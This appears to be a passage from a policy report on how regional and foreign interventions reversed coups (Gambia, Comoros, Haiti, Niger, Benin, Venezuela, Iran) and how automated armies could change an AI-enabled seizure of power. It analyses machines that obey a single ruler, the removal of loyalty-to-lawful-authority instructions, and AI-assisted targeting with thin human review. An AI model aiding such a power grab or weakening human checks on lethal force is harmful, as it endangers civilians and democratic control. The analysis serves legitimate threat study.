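On 19 January, about two hours after Barrow took his oath, the UN Security Council voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 2337, reproduced in full in its *Security Endorses Recognition by African Union, Regional States, of Adama Barrow* (2017). The Council endorsed the recognition of Barrow as president, asked Jammeh to hand over power and supported ECOWAS in ensuring respect for the result "by political means first". It also reminded the Gambian security forces of their duty to place themselves at the disposal of the elected authorities, so an officer who disobeyed Jammeh could cite the resolution.

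The UN Security Council's resolution did not authorise force. Senegal's draft had included the phrase "all necessary measures", but this was dropped because Russia, Egypt, Bolivia and others objected (Associated Press, *UN adopts resolution backing Gambia’s new President Barrow*). In the Council's minutes, *Peace consolidation in West Africa* (2017), Uruguay's ambassador insists that authorisation must be explicit and given in advance, and that the text contains none. The Associated Press (2017) wrongly reported the next day that the Council had approved the intervention, and the Africa Center for Strategic Studies repeats the mistake. Nussberger (2017), in *The Post-Election Crisis in The Gambia*, says the Council "non-authorized" the use of force, as it had in 2015 over Syria and Yemen.

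ECOWAS therefore had to rely mainly on Barrow's invitation. Under the traditional rule, only a government in effective control of a country can invite foreign troops, regardless of how it came to power. When Barrow made his appeal, he controlled very little beyond the Gambian embassy in Dakar. Niyo finds a newer view in African practice, that an elected leader can invite troops even without effective control. Williams knew of earlier interventions on behalf of elected presidents ousted in coups, but of none that installed a president who had never governed.

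The Russian and British representatives both said on the day of the Security Council vote that Barrow was entitled to ask for military help. A commentator on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog concluded that the deployment was most likely lawful for that reason. Niyo, however, regards such operations as legally uncertain unless the Security Council authorises them or a government in effective control consents. The Gambia had also signed ECOWAS agreements that allow intervention after the overthrow of an elected government, but lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent to an invasion years in advance.

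The threats did the most to remove Jammeh without bloodshed, but they are harder to defend legally than the deployment and were probably the least lawful part of the operation. ECOWAS started making them in mid-December, when Jammeh was still the lawful president and Barrow had not yet taken office. The International Court of Justice has held that a threat is illegal if the force itself would be. The law professor Mohamed Helal applies that test in Opinio Juris' *Crisis in The Gambia* (2017) and argues that the threats were unlawful because enforcing an election result is not a lawful reason to use force. The legal scholar Manuel Brunner would allow a threat if it came with a statement that force would follow only on a valid legal basis, but he finds that most of the threats against Jammeh fail even this test.

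The rule on who may invite foreign troops could matter a great deal after an AI-enabled coup. If the right depends on effective control, only a ruler whose machines hold the whole country has it, and that ruler could bring in a patron's soldiers. An elected president who escapes abroad could invite troops to oppose the ruler if the right depends on election instead. Governments would probably choose whichever rule suited them, as ECOWAS did.

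### Would the threat have worked against machines?

Suppose Jammeh had had the same dispute with the same neighbours, but with drones and armed robots in place of soldiers.

Geography would have helped ECOWAS just as much if Jammeh had ruled through automated forces. Senegal would still have surrounded the country except at the coast, and Jammeh's estate would still have been one kilometre from the border. Few other countries sit almost entirely inside a stronger neighbour, so most interventions would lack this advantage.

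If Jammeh's forces had been automated, the region would still have agreed that Barrow had won, since the army had nothing to do with the vote count. But Barrow might not have escaped. He had only unarmed volunteers as bodyguards, yet he reached Senegal, as did the head of the electoral commission. A network of cameras and drones along the border might have stopped them both. ECOWAS could still have recognised Barrow as president if he had been imprisoned, but he could not have taken the oath in Dakar and asked for troops the same afternoon, as he did.

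Automated forces would not have made Jammeh more popular with other presidents. Those presidents might have been more eager to remove him if they feared that he would use the machines against them or sell them to rebels in Casamance. He might still have lacked a patron, depending on who supplied the machines.

The army's small size is a less dependable cause. The Gambia had few soldiers partly because it has few people, and a ruler who can buy machines does not face that limit. If a small armed drone cost $1,000, the $11.4 million that Jammeh took into exile would have paid for more than 11,000 of them. Drones alone do not make an army, so ECOWAS might still have won easily, but this would have been hard to know beforehand. Even estimates of the number of Gambian soldiers differed by more than a factor of three.

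The threat would have been less believable if Jammeh had commanded machines that were certain to fight. Nigeria and Senegal were willing to invade partly because they expected few losses, and they expected few losses partly because the Gambian army was unlikely to resist much. Nigeria held back in Côte d'Ivoire, where it expected a real battle. The governments behind the Gambian operation might also have held back against such machines, and Jammeh could have guessed that.

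With a force that still obeyed him, Jammeh would have had less reason to accept exile and might have waited to see whether ECOWAS would really attack. He rejected asylum in December and again on 13 January, and took it only when the alternative was capture by an army that his own soldiers would not resist.

Rulers in Jammeh's position may now find such offers less attractive. According to Africanews, ECOWAS has since created a tribunal for his crimes. The tribunal may well be compatible with the promises of 2017, which covered his safety and his lawful property, but the next ruler who hears a similar promise will know about it.

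The soldiers' refusal to fight is the reason for the threat's success that automation would most clearly remove. Badjie said he refused because he loved his men and did not want to lose them in a stupid fight. Lieutenant Jallow preferred exile to obeying his orders. The battalion commanders could see that Jammeh was finished and that the Security Council was on Barrow's side. None of this would affect a machine that simply carries out its owner's orders, because it has no life to save or career to protect under the next president, and it does not watch for signs that other machines are about to give up.

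A partly automated regime would still depend to some extent on people who could quit. About half of Jammeh's ministers had resigned by 19 January, and the technicians who charge, repair and update a drone fleet could also leave. But their departure would weaken the regime more slowly than a mutiny would. Machines that were already charged and armed could fight for days without them, and the military confrontation in the Gambia lasted less than a week.

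Machines could be less useful than soldiers to a ruler like Jammeh if their designers built them to obey the lawful president and to treat the electoral commission's result as settling who that was. Such machines would all have changed sides when Jammeh's term ended, a day before Badjie recognised Barrow. But Jammeh had 22 years to shape his army before he lost an election, and any ruler with that much time could have those instructions removed.

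## What happened after seizures of power in the Comoros, Haiti, Niger and Benin?

The Gambia was an easy case for ECOWAS in almost every respect, but four other seizures of power went differently. In 1995 French troops threw a band of mercenaries out of the Comoros. Haiti's junta agreed to step down in 1994 while the American invasion force was in the air. ECOWAS threatened to invade Niger in 2023 but never did. In December 2025 Nigeria bombed mutinous soldiers in Benin on the day they tried to take power. The Comoros are probably the nearest precedent for an automated regime, because the group that took over was so small.

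### The Comoros: a state held by a few dozen men

The Comoros are a poor group of islands between Mozambique and Madagascar. The French mercenary Bob Denard dominated them from 1978 to 1989, before the coup of 1995. According to Bruyere-Ostells's *Le « temps local » des mercenaires (1978-1989)*, Denard overthrew the president in May 1978 with 22 men, brought back an earlier president, Ahmed Abdallah, and set up a Presidential Guard under his own officers. By 1989 the guard had about 700 men, about thirty of them European officers, in a country of about 400,000 people.

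The guard's thirty European officers depended on the Comorians under them but could not fully trust them. Comorian soldiers and sergeants in the guard plotted against the officers in 1985, and another plot failed in 1987. A ruler with automated forces could keep the thirty officers, or fewer, and do without the other 670 men.

Denard also depended on support from South Africa and France. South Africa paid for the guard, at an average of about €4.8 million a year in recent money by Denard's figure. In return it got a listening post that picked up radio traffic from Angola and Mozambique. It also got Comorian passports for its agents, who used them to get round an arms embargo. France knew about the 1978 coup in advance and later helped to train the guard. But as the Cold War wound down, both countries lost interest. Yosy and Cooper (2003) report in *Comoro Islands, since 1975*, a history on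 an enthusiasts' military website, that South Africa halved the guard's budget when Denard refused to leave.

In November 1989 the mercenaries staged a fake attack on the palace to persuade Abdallah that he still needed them. One of the mercenaries killed him during the talks that followed. French troops arrived within weeks and the mercenaries left, armed and in uniform, according to Yosy and Cooper.

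Denard returned to the Comoros by ship on 28 September 1995 with about 33 men. They captured President Said Mohamed Djohar and took the capital, Moroni, before the army reacted. Denard then revived his old guard, put heavy machine guns around the two airports and began forming a civilian government.

Outside estimates of his force varied. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported about 20 mercenaries and dozens of Comorian rebels on the second day. After the surrender, Deseret News' *Mercenary who took over Comoros Islands gives up* (1995) reported two dozen mercenaries and 300 soldiers at his base. Other estimates of the number of Comorians involved went up to 700.

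The French prime minister, Alain Juppé, at first said that France would not intervene. Jessel (1995), in *Dawn invasion ends short-lived uprising*, reports that French officials said they changed their minds because of the damage to the islands' future and the outrage abroad. The Comorian prime minister, Caabi el-Yachroutou, who had taken refuge in the French embassy, had also asked France for help under a 1978 defence agreement.

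France put its forces on alert on the evening of the coup and by 1 October had assembled them on Mayotte, a French island 40 minutes away by air. The operation involved 1,163 people, ten transport planes, a frigate and two patrol boats. France assembled them in under three days only because it already had troops on Réunion and Mayotte and in Djibouti.

Commandos landed on the beaches during the night of 3 October, and the main force followed at dawn. According to Deseret News' *Mercenary surrenders on Comoros* (1995), about 40 commandos who came ashore in inflatable boats fought 30 Comorian soldiers and four mercenaries. Other skirmishes broke out on the roads into Moroni. In all, five people on the rebel side died and about ten were wounded, while one French soldier was lightly injured.

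Most of Denard's men hardly fought. The garrison of one camp did not move while a French helicopter armed with a cannon was nearby, and had abandoned the camp by the next morning. Denard let French soldiers enter his own camp without a shot being fired, and told French television that he would not resist and wanted only "to leave honourably". He surrendered on 5 October, a week after he had landed.

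Yachroutou had meanwhile announced an amnesty on the radio for the Comorian soldiers, though not for the mercenaries. This gave several hundred soldiers a good reason to desert about thirty mercenaries. Drones can't be induced to desert this way, but Denard himself decided not to fight, and he might have made the same decision with machines if he thought the French would win anyway.

France removed Denard but did not immediately return Djohar to office. It flew Djohar to Réunion, and Yachroutou formed a government without him. Asked whether Djohar might return, Yachroutou answered "I don't think so", according to Deseret News' *Leader of coup departs as troops hail amnesty* (1995). Djohar regained the presidency for two months in early 1996, before an election replaced him. Jessel thought Paris did not seem distressed by his removal. Foreign governments that intervene at an ousted leader's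 request may prefer to see someone else in office.

### Haiti: a junta that gave way after three years

In September 1991 General Raoul Cédras led a coup against Jean-Bertrand Aristide, Haiti's first freely elected president. Aristide went into exile, and the soldiers stayed in power for three years despite sanctions. They had made earlier agreements to leave, and Deseret News' *Invasion of Haiti is barely averted* reports that Cédras broke the most recent one in October 1993.

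By the summer of 1994 the United Nations had authorised the use of force in Haiti, which ECOWAS never obtained for the Gambia, and American staff officers had prepared two plans. In the first, paratroopers would take Port-au-Prince by force. In the second, the junta would let the Americans in, and they would stay for about 180 days before handing over to a UN mission. Some senior officers feared that the paratroopers would be too exposed if the Haitian army resisted strongly, so they added Marines. The officers who had written the plan thought this greatly exaggerated the threat from Haiti's army, which had only about 7,000 men.

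On 17 September President Clinton ordered US forces to prepare to invade. He also sent former president Jimmy Carter, Senator Sam Nunn and Colin Powell, the former head of the armed forces, to negotiate, according to the Clinton Library's *Haiti Topic Guide*. They talked with Cédras through the weekend. On Sunday evening 61 planes took off carrying paratroopers, and Cédras accepted the terms after he learned of this. The Virginian-Pilot's *With Warplanes on Way, Invasion Averted* reports that the planes then turned back to North Carolina. The next day 20,000 American troops landed unopposed, according to Sky HISTORY's *U.S. forces land on Haiti*. Aristide returned on 15 October.

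Clinton said Cédras agreed to give up power only once he had evidence that the planes were on their way. Clinton had reason to say this because he wanted credit for the threat, but the timing supports him. Cédras had held out through three years of sanctions and a day of talks with a former president, then changed his mind within hours of the take-off.

Automation would probably have changed less in Haiti than in the Gambia, where Jammeh's soldiers had announced that they would not fight. Haiti's leaders gave in before anyone could find out whether their soldiers would. Cédras had to judge whether he would lose and what would happen to him afterwards, and machines would have changed his judgment only if they could hold off the United States. A poor country's drone fleet could not have done that, though it might have killed enough paratroopers to make Clinton hesitate, since the Americans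 had left Somalia only months earlier after losing soldiers there.

### Niger: an ultimatum that nobody enforced

On 26 July 2023 the guards of President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger locked him in his residence. Their commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, took power. The army's leaders sided with the guards the next day and said they wanted to avoid bloodshed.

ECOWAS imposed sanctions and on 30 July gave the junta a week to release and reinstate Bazoum, or face measures that might include force. The deadline passed, and on 10 August ECOWAS ordered its members to activate their standby force, made up of units that governments promise to lend when needed. A week later its commissioner for peace and security, Abdel-Fatau Musah, said the military chiefs had chosen a date for the invasion. ECOWAS never invaded, and in February 2024 it lifted most of the sanctions with Bazoum still a prisoner.

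Nigeria would have had to supply most of the troops, and many Nigerians opposed intervention. President Bola Tinubu informed the Senate of the plans, and on 5 August the senators urged him to find a political solution instead. Opposition was strongest in the north, where people on both sides of the long border with Niger share languages, families and trade. Zhu, who was doing research in Lagos when the news arrived, recalls in *The Logic of Regional Intervention in West Africa* (2025) that people immediately began arguing about intervention, some in favour and others firmly against.

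The junta also had allies in Mali and Burkina Faso, which were under military rule themselves. On 31 July they declared that they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war against them. This meant that ECOWAS might have to fight the armies of three countries that were still its members. Mali and Burkina Faso were weaker patrons than Russia or China, discussed earlier, but their support seems to have been enough to deter an intervention.

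Niger is more than a hundred times the size of the Gambia, and its army had fought jihadists for years. Foreign troops would have had to take Niamey, the capital, and then perhaps guard a restored president against his own soldiers for years. France and the United States together already had about 2,500 troops in the country but did not use them against the junta.

Finally, the junta held Bazoum, along with his wife and son. The Associated Press reported that officers told an American diplomat they would kill Bazoum if Niger's neighbours attacked. This was deterrence by punishment, and it required almost no resources. The threat can't be the whole explanation, because Denard also held a president captive and France attacked anyway. But France was fairly indifferent to whether Djohar governed again, while ECOWAS wanted Bazoum back in office, so his death would have defeated the purpose of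 an invasion.

Defence Watch Africa's *ECOWAS Security Architecture Under Pressure* (2026) argues that ECOWAS's threat to use force in Niger showed resolve but also exposed divisions over whether to intervene, whether intervention was feasible and what a regional war would lead to. The junta could see those divisions too. The failure hurt ECOWAS, because Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso formed their own alliance and left the organisation.

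The week's notice probably helped the junta, which used it to close the airspace, collect promises of support and fill a stadium in the capital with supporters. But ECOWAS probably could not have succeeded by attacking sooner. The guards held Bazoum from the first hour and had the army's backing from the second day, so an attack on the third day would have faced most of the same obstacles.

### Benin: air strikes on the same day

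Early on 7 December 2025, soldiers under Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri attacked the residence of Benin's president, Patrice Talon, seized the state television station and announced that they had deposed him. Talon's guard drove the attackers off. The mutineers held the television station and a camp in Cotonou, the largest city, but they had not captured Talon and did not have the support of most of the army.

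Talon's government asked Nigeria for help twice that day, according to Tinubu's office, first for aircraft and then for ground troops. Nigerian jets took control of the airspace and struck the mutineers, and by evening Talon said on television that the situation was under control. ECOWAS announced that it was sending troops from Nigeria, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone. France provided surveillance and logistics, and the head of Benin's presidential guard later said that French special forces had helped clear out the remaining mutineers. A few days later, about 200 Nigerian and Ivorian soldiers were in Benin.

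The government reported casualties on both sides in the fighting at the residence, and the attackers also fatally wounded a general's wife. Police arrested about a dozen soldiers on the first day, but Tigri escaped.

The same Nigerian president faced the coups in Niger and Benin, which both border Nigeria. He went to the Senate first over Niger in 2023, but in 2025 he sent jets to Benin and got the Senate's approval two days later. Benin is far smaller than Niger, and no neighbouring army had offered to fight for Tigri. Benin's president was also free, so he could request help without raising many of the legal doubts about Barrow's invitation in the Gambia.

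Talon's loyal troops probably helped Nigeria more than his signed request for help did. The mutineers were already losing when Nigeria intervened. The loyal troops had confined them to a few places, so the pilots had definite targets and the troops could retake the ground afterwards.

Soldiers seized power in Guinea-Bissau eleven days before the coup attempt in Benin. ECOWAS suspended Guinea-Bissau and sent mediators but did not use force, although it had a military mission stationed there. Its response in Benin therefore did not simply reflect a greater willingness to use force since 2023.

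### How much depends on acting early?

| Case | Time before foreign troops or jets arrived | Who asked for them | Size of the country | Outside support for the plotters | Did the plotters' forces fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comoros, 1995 | Six days | The prime minister, from the French embassy | Very small; the coup affected one island | None | Briefly, then they surrendered |
| Haiti, 1991–94 | Three years | The exiled president; the UN authorised force | 28,000 square km | None that would fight | The leaders gave way first |
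| Niger, 2023 | Never arrived | The captive president appealed for help | 1.27 million square km | Mali and Burkina Faso | No invasion; the army backed the junta |
| Benin, 2025 | Hours | The sitting president | 115,000 square km | None | Yes, but most of the army opposed them |

The quickest response needed the fewest soldiers. Some jets and a couple of hundred troops were enough in Benin, where the plotters never controlled the country. France sent over a thousand people to a small island in the Comoros after Denard had held it for six days. The United States landed 20,000 troops in Haiti to replace a junta that had ruled for three years.

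That pattern exaggerates the value of speed. Governments move fastest where they expect to win easily, so quick interventions would tend to succeed even if speed made no difference. A junta can also consolidate control and still lose to a foreign army, as in Haiti in 1994 and Sierra Leone in 1998. The United States was so much stronger than Haiti that the junta's three years in power hardly affected the likely result of a battle.

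Delay seems to matter because plotters can use the time to gain support and weapons. In Niger, they won over the rest of the army within a day or two and had two allies within five days. In six days, Denard gained neither a patron nor weapons better than machine guns, so he was nearly as easy to remove on the last day as on the first. Delay hurts an intervention most when the outside power is only somewhat stronger than the regime, as Nigeria was in Niger. A superpower facing a small state can wait with less risk to the intervention, though the delay may harm the people living under the regime.

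### Would automation shorten the time available?

In an ordinary coup, time passes between the television announcement and real control because officers have to decide whom to obey. This took about a day in Niger, while in Benin the officers sided against the plotters. If plotters seized command of a fully automated army, they could gain control within minutes, leaving no loyal units for a foreign air force to support.

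Foreign governments could hardly respond that fast. In 1995 France needed three days to gather its troops and almost three more to plan and launch the attack, even though it had bases nearby and very little to fear from the defenders. ECOWAS gave Niger's junta a week. Politics caused most of the delay over Niger and some of the delay in France, where Juppé had to reverse himself in public. Better aircraft or AI would not remove those political delays. A government that wanted to act within hours would have to decide before any coup took place, for example through a treaty under which an elected president could call for help by sending a signal.

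Even Benin's quick rescue would be hard to repeat. Nigeria could act within hours because Talon was alive, free and able to telephone, which might not be true of a president surrounded by the plotters' machines.

Foreign forces would have longer to affect the outcome if the army were only partly automated. The plotters might control the drones while human battalions stayed in their barracks, waiting to see who would win, and foreign jets could then help decide the outcome, as they did in Benin. The same could happen in a fully automated army if its fleets had separate commanders and the plotters had captured only one fleet. A fully automated army under a single command is the most dangerous arrangement, but also the furthest off.

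A regime can control a country without being able to keep foreigners out. Denard controlled the Comoros within hours but never became able to keep foreign forces out. A small group that used a few thousand imported drones to seize a state might crush all resistance at home on the first day but remain an easy target for a foreign air force for months, until it had bought or built proper defences. In that case, outsiders would have about as much time to intervene as they have now.

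If plotters took over a national army that was already automated, the machines that the old government bought to deter its neighbours would deter them for the new ruler from the first day. There might then be no early period in which outside powers could intervene at little risk, and they would start from a position like that of the United States towards Haiti or ECOWAS towards Niger.

### The ECOWAS force in late 2026

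West Africa has more practice at reversing coups than any other region, but its standing arrangements are still too slow for this kind of emergency. In August 2026, three years after announcing that a date had been set for invading Niger, Musah promised a brigade by the middle of 2027. allAfrica's *Ecowas to Deploy Regional Stabilisation Force in 2027* (2026) describes him inspecting equipment that China had donated, including camp beds and communications gear for a field headquarters. The equipment had sat in a barracks in Abuja for years because its intended depot in Sierra Leone was not ready.

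The timetable has since slipped. At a meeting in Dakar in November, the region's military chiefs agreed on a plan to have the force in service before December 2027, according to Afriquinfos' *La CEDEAO en ordre pour lancer sa Force anti-terroriste régionale* (2026). Its structure may be visible by July. The chiefs had not settled how to fund or equip it, or where to put its command post. ECOWAS describes it as a counter-terrorism brigade, and the meeting's agenda was jihadists, traffickers and security at sea. The brigade could be sent against a coup, but it would probably be busy elsewhere.

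In the same month, inspectors visited the Nigerian units intended for the standby force, including an infantry battalion, aircraft, a naval vessel and a signals squadron. ECOWAS reported that the inspectors found useful capabilities but also shortcomings in medical support, communications, maintenance and supplies. These shortcomings would be a serious problem in a long campaign in a country the size of Niger, but not in an operation like the one in Benin, which took place next door and was mostly over in a day.

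ECOWAS also has fewer soldiers to call on because Mali, which contributed troops to the Gambian operation in 2017, has left along with Burkina Faso and Niger. Defence Watch Africa notes that ECOWAS interventions in Liberia and Sierra Leone in the 1990s already depended on Nigeria's political will, weapons and money. That dependence has probably grown. In Benin, the Nigerian jets were in action before any regional force had assembled. Until the new brigade exists, anyone planning a coup in West Africa has to consider mainly how Nigeria's president will respond that day.

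## Does capturing or killing the ruler end the regime? Venezuela and Iran in 2026

A foreign government can try to remove a dictator without attacking the rest of the country. On 3 January 2026, US special forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and on 28 February a US-Israeli air strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Both regimes were still in power in December. An automated regime might be easier to destroy by removing its ruler because so few people run it, but its machines might also keep fighting without one.

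### How US forces captured Maduro

The raid took months to prepare. American ships and aircraft gathered in the region, and an aircraft carrier joined them in mid-November. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said that by early December the intelligence agencies knew enough about Maduro's daily habits to go ahead (Breaking Defense, *150 aircraft, cyber effects and ‘overwhelming force’*, 2026). They even knew the names of his pets. Bad weather then delayed the raid.

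President Trump gave the order late on 2 January. More than 150 aircraft took off from 20 bases, and helicopters carried the capture team towards Caracas about 100 feet above the water. They reached Maduro's compound a little over two hours after the order. Trump said the soldiers grabbed Maduro as he tried to flee to a safe room. Two and a half hours later the force was back over the sea with Maduro and his wife. Defenders hit one aircraft, but it returned safely, and no Americans died.

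The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, studied satellite images of four of the sites. Its *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe* reports that more than 200 special operations troops were in Caracas that night. The Americans attacked just enough radars and missile batteries to open a corridor for the helicopters, and left many of Venezuela's other air defences alone. They also hit a depot for armoured vehicles, which could have overrun the lightly armed raiders, and a building that probably held back-up generators for the bunkers.

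Venezuela's armed forces made the American raid much easier. They had left missile launchers in the open without camouflage, despite months of American build-up. Their commanders reacted too late to stop the force from entering Caracas, partly because of jamming and possibly because of cyberattacks. CSIS attributes the armed forces' poor condition to years of neglect, corruption, low morale and cronyism.

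It is unclear how much the cyberattacks mattered. Trump said the lights in Caracas went out "due to a certain expertise we have", and Caine mentioned Cyber Command among the agencies that had opened the way. But RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, points out that Venezuela's power grid had been failing for years and that the Americans also used jamming and graphite bombs, which disable power lines. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether the air defences were working. RUSI concludes that hacking could have supported the raid but could not have replaced the aircraft and troops. The raid is therefore weak evidence of whether hackers could disable an army of robots.

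Many of Maduro's bodyguards were Cuban, and Cuba announced that 32 of its soldiers and police officers had died. Venezuelan officials counted at least 24 of their own security officers among the dead (Garcia Cano, Madhani and Janetsky, 2026, *At least 24 Venezuelan security officers killed in US operation*). CSIS estimates about 75 deaths in all, including two civilians it could identify. Venezuela's defence ministry puts the total at 83 (Christou, 2026, *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction*).

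Two people with knowledge of the operation said that the US military used Claude during the raid as well as in preparing for it, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). Axios could not establish what Claude did. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation.

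### Who governed Venezuela afterwards

Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president within days. The Americans had left her a working state. They had not struck the headquarters of the regular armed forces or the naval ships moored near one of their targets. CSIS suggests Washington may already have decided to work through the existing government and wanted the army to keep order. Trump then warned that if Rodríguez didn't "do what's right" she would pay a price "probably bigger than Maduro".

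The Venezuelan military swore on Instagram not to rest until it had rescued its "legitimate President", but Rodríguez made deals with the Americans. In September she appeared at the presidential palace beside the US energy secretary, who had come to sign oil agreements with Chevron and Eni (Guevara, 2026, *Delcy Rodríguez Comments on Potential Presidential Elections in Venezuela*). At the end of October she was still promising elections without giving a date. In MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026), she argues that she should stay in charge because only someone who knows the Venezuelan state from the inside can lead the transition.

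Capturing Maduro changed Venezuela's policies but left most of the regime in place. That seems to have suited Washington, which needed somebody who could sign contracts and have them carried out. The United States did not try to destroy the regime, so the raid is a poor test of whether the regime could have survived such an attempt.

### The attack on Iran's leadership

*Decapitation Without Collapse* (Tocci, 2026) describes regime change as the explicit aim of the United States and Israel in their war against Iran. The first strikes killed Khamenei, who was 86, and wounded his son Mojtaba.

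AI played a larger and better documented part in this war than in the raid on Caracas. The US military used the Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture and suggests what to attack and with which weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have before they had it. The White House counted over 13,000 targets in 38 days, including more than 2,000 used for command and control.

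In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) explains that Maven included Claude, and that officers could ask for ranked lists of targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders. Officers were supposed to review every target before a strike. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. Officials blamed outdated maps. Critics worry that people don't check targets enough when software produces them this quickly. None of these accounts credits AI with finding Khamenei.

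Iran replaced its leader quickly. An interim council took over, and about a week after the strike the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, elected Mojtaba. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 16, 2026*, past and present commanders of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful force separate from the regular army, did much of the campaigning for him. In *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran’s regime*, Vatanka (2026) thought the Guard's growing power mattered more than the succession. US intelligence expected the regime to survive in a weaker but more hardline form.

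It has been hard to tell who is really in charge. Mojtaba has not appeared in public since the strike. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) report in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that he did not send even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group of soldiers, clerics and civilians making the decisions. Israeli officials said in August that Mojtaba was badly wounded, and former intelligence figures from both countries told Perry (2026) for *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* that the Guard might dominate key decisions.

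By December, however, *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026) described Mojtaba as consolidating power through written messages and chosen deputies. The most important is Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guard in the 1980s and has run the Supreme National Security Council since August. Whichever account is closest to the truth, the Iranian state kept working and fighting for months while hardly anyone could say what its ruler wanted.

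### How Iran fought on

Iran had prepared for the loss of its commanders. Its "mosaic defence", which a Guard general introduced in 2005, divides the Guard into regional units that can operate without orders from above (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Each of the 31 provinces has its own Guard headquarters and chain of command, and an analyst told RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, that these commands can still function if they lose contact with Tehran.

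Iran began attacking Israel and American bases in the Gulf and Jordan almost at once. It fired missiles and drones for days, causing casualties and grounding flights across the region. The National (2026) reported that the scale of the attacks surprised many people. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that bombing the capital had no effect on the country's ability to fight.

Some of the weapons hit Oman, which had been mediating nuclear talks. "What happened in Oman was not our choice," Araghchi said in an interview quoted in Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026). He said the units were isolated and were following general instructions given in advance. According to the Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, he was attributing the attack to a mistake by units that nobody could reach directly. Araghchi had an obvious reason to disown an attack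 on a mediator, so his account may not be the whole truth, but it fits how the Guard had organised itself.

Human crews also have limits that machines don't. In March the Israeli military said that some Iranian missile crews were refusing to go to their launch sites for fear of air strikes, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026*. Israel had good reason to spread such reports during a war. Even if they were true, the refusals were not common enough to stop the launches.

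Iran could also raise energy prices around the world by attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. The United States responded in mid-April with a blockade of Iranian ports. It lifted the blockade in mid-June, a day after the two sides signed an interim deal that gave them 60 days to negotiate, according to AP's *US Reimposes Blockade on Iran After Tehran's Attacks on Ships in Hormuz* (2026). The deal did not last. The Straits Times' *Iran declares Strait of Hormuz closed as ‘unauthorised’ vessel hit* (2026) reports that on 11 July the Guard declared the strait closed "until further notice" after a vessel on an unapproved route came under fire. The United States reimposed the blockade within days.

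Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026), published later that month, argues that the war had achieved none of its main political aims. The regime had not collapsed or given in, and Iran was still hitting countries that hosted American bases, choosing targets such as ports and energy plants to raise the cost of the war gradually. It now also refused to give up control of the strait.

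The two sides were still deadlocked in early December. Rezaei said the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions, including an end to the blockade and the release of frozen Iranian money. He said American bases in Europe and data centres in the Gulf would be targets if the war resumed. The United States said the strait was open and that it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out. But a British naval centre counted at least 17 attacks on ships in November, according to Inquisitr's *Iran says all 7 of its conditions must be met* (2026). On 4 December an American F-16 went down nearby, probably hit by a missile.

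Iran has suffered heavily for holding out. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that more than 5,000 citizens had died. ABC News' *War-weary Iranians face cuts in electricity, heating gas and even bread* (2026) describes planned power cuts in Tehran, a currency at a record low and fears of new protests like those that security forces crushed early in the year, killing thousands. The regime may still fall, but if it does, nine months of war and shortages will probably have contributed more than Khamenei's death.

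### Why neither regime fell with its ruler

In both countries other people were ready to govern. In Venezuela, Rodríguez knew the ministries and the oil industry. Iran had a council to govern until a new leader was chosen, an assembly with the legal right to choose one, and a Revolutionary Guard with its own troops and commanders. Two days into the war, Tocci predicted that Iran's regime would survive for this reason. Khamenei had arbitrated among many overlapping institutions, whereas Saddam Hussein's Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi's Libya centred on one man.

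Iraq and Libya don't show what happens when a personalist regime suddenly loses its ruler, because Saddam and Gaddafi had both lost their capitals months before their enemies caught them. The best evidence from 2026 comes from regimes with many potential successors, so it can't show that a one-man regime would survive a strike like the one on Khamenei.

An automated regime would lack many of the people who kept the regimes in Venezuela and Iran going. Its ruler might have removed them on purpose, because a vice president who can run the country or a general with loyal troops can also stage a coup. After the ruler's death, much would depend on what the machines did when the orders stopped. Iran's commanders and clerics could decide how to respond during the crisis, but in a fully automated regime the ruler or the engineers would have to decide in advance.

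### Could anyone reach an automated ruler?

Automated guards would avoid some of the mistakes that helped the Americans in Caracas. They could watch the sky all night without losing attention, and could open fire without anyone having to wake a general first. A ruler with few servants and no human bodyguards would also be harder to spy on. CSIS notes that the Americans collected intelligence on the ground as well as from above. A household full of people gives spies many chances to do that.

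Neglect and corruption could damage an automated force too. Someone has to buy, test and repair the machines, and a dishonest supplier can leave a robot army as helpless as Venezuela's missile crews were. Jamming would be a bigger problem for drones that depend on a central computer than for soldiers who can act on their own judgment. Attackers with a system like Maven can also search far more images and signals for one person than they could a few years ago.

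A ruler who commands machines directly would find it harder to hide than Mojtaba does. Mojtaba can send a letter by messenger, and people who know him or have their own reasons to obey will act on it. Machines need electronic messages that they can verify, and a foreign intelligence service could try to trace those messages. The ruler could send fewer of them, but then the machines would have to make more decisions on their own.

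### A regime with no successor

In the simplest case, the machines obey only one person. If that person dies, the drones land or carry on with their last task until their batteries run out, and no one can give them new orders. A single missile might then end the regime, whereas ending Haiti's took 20,000 troops.

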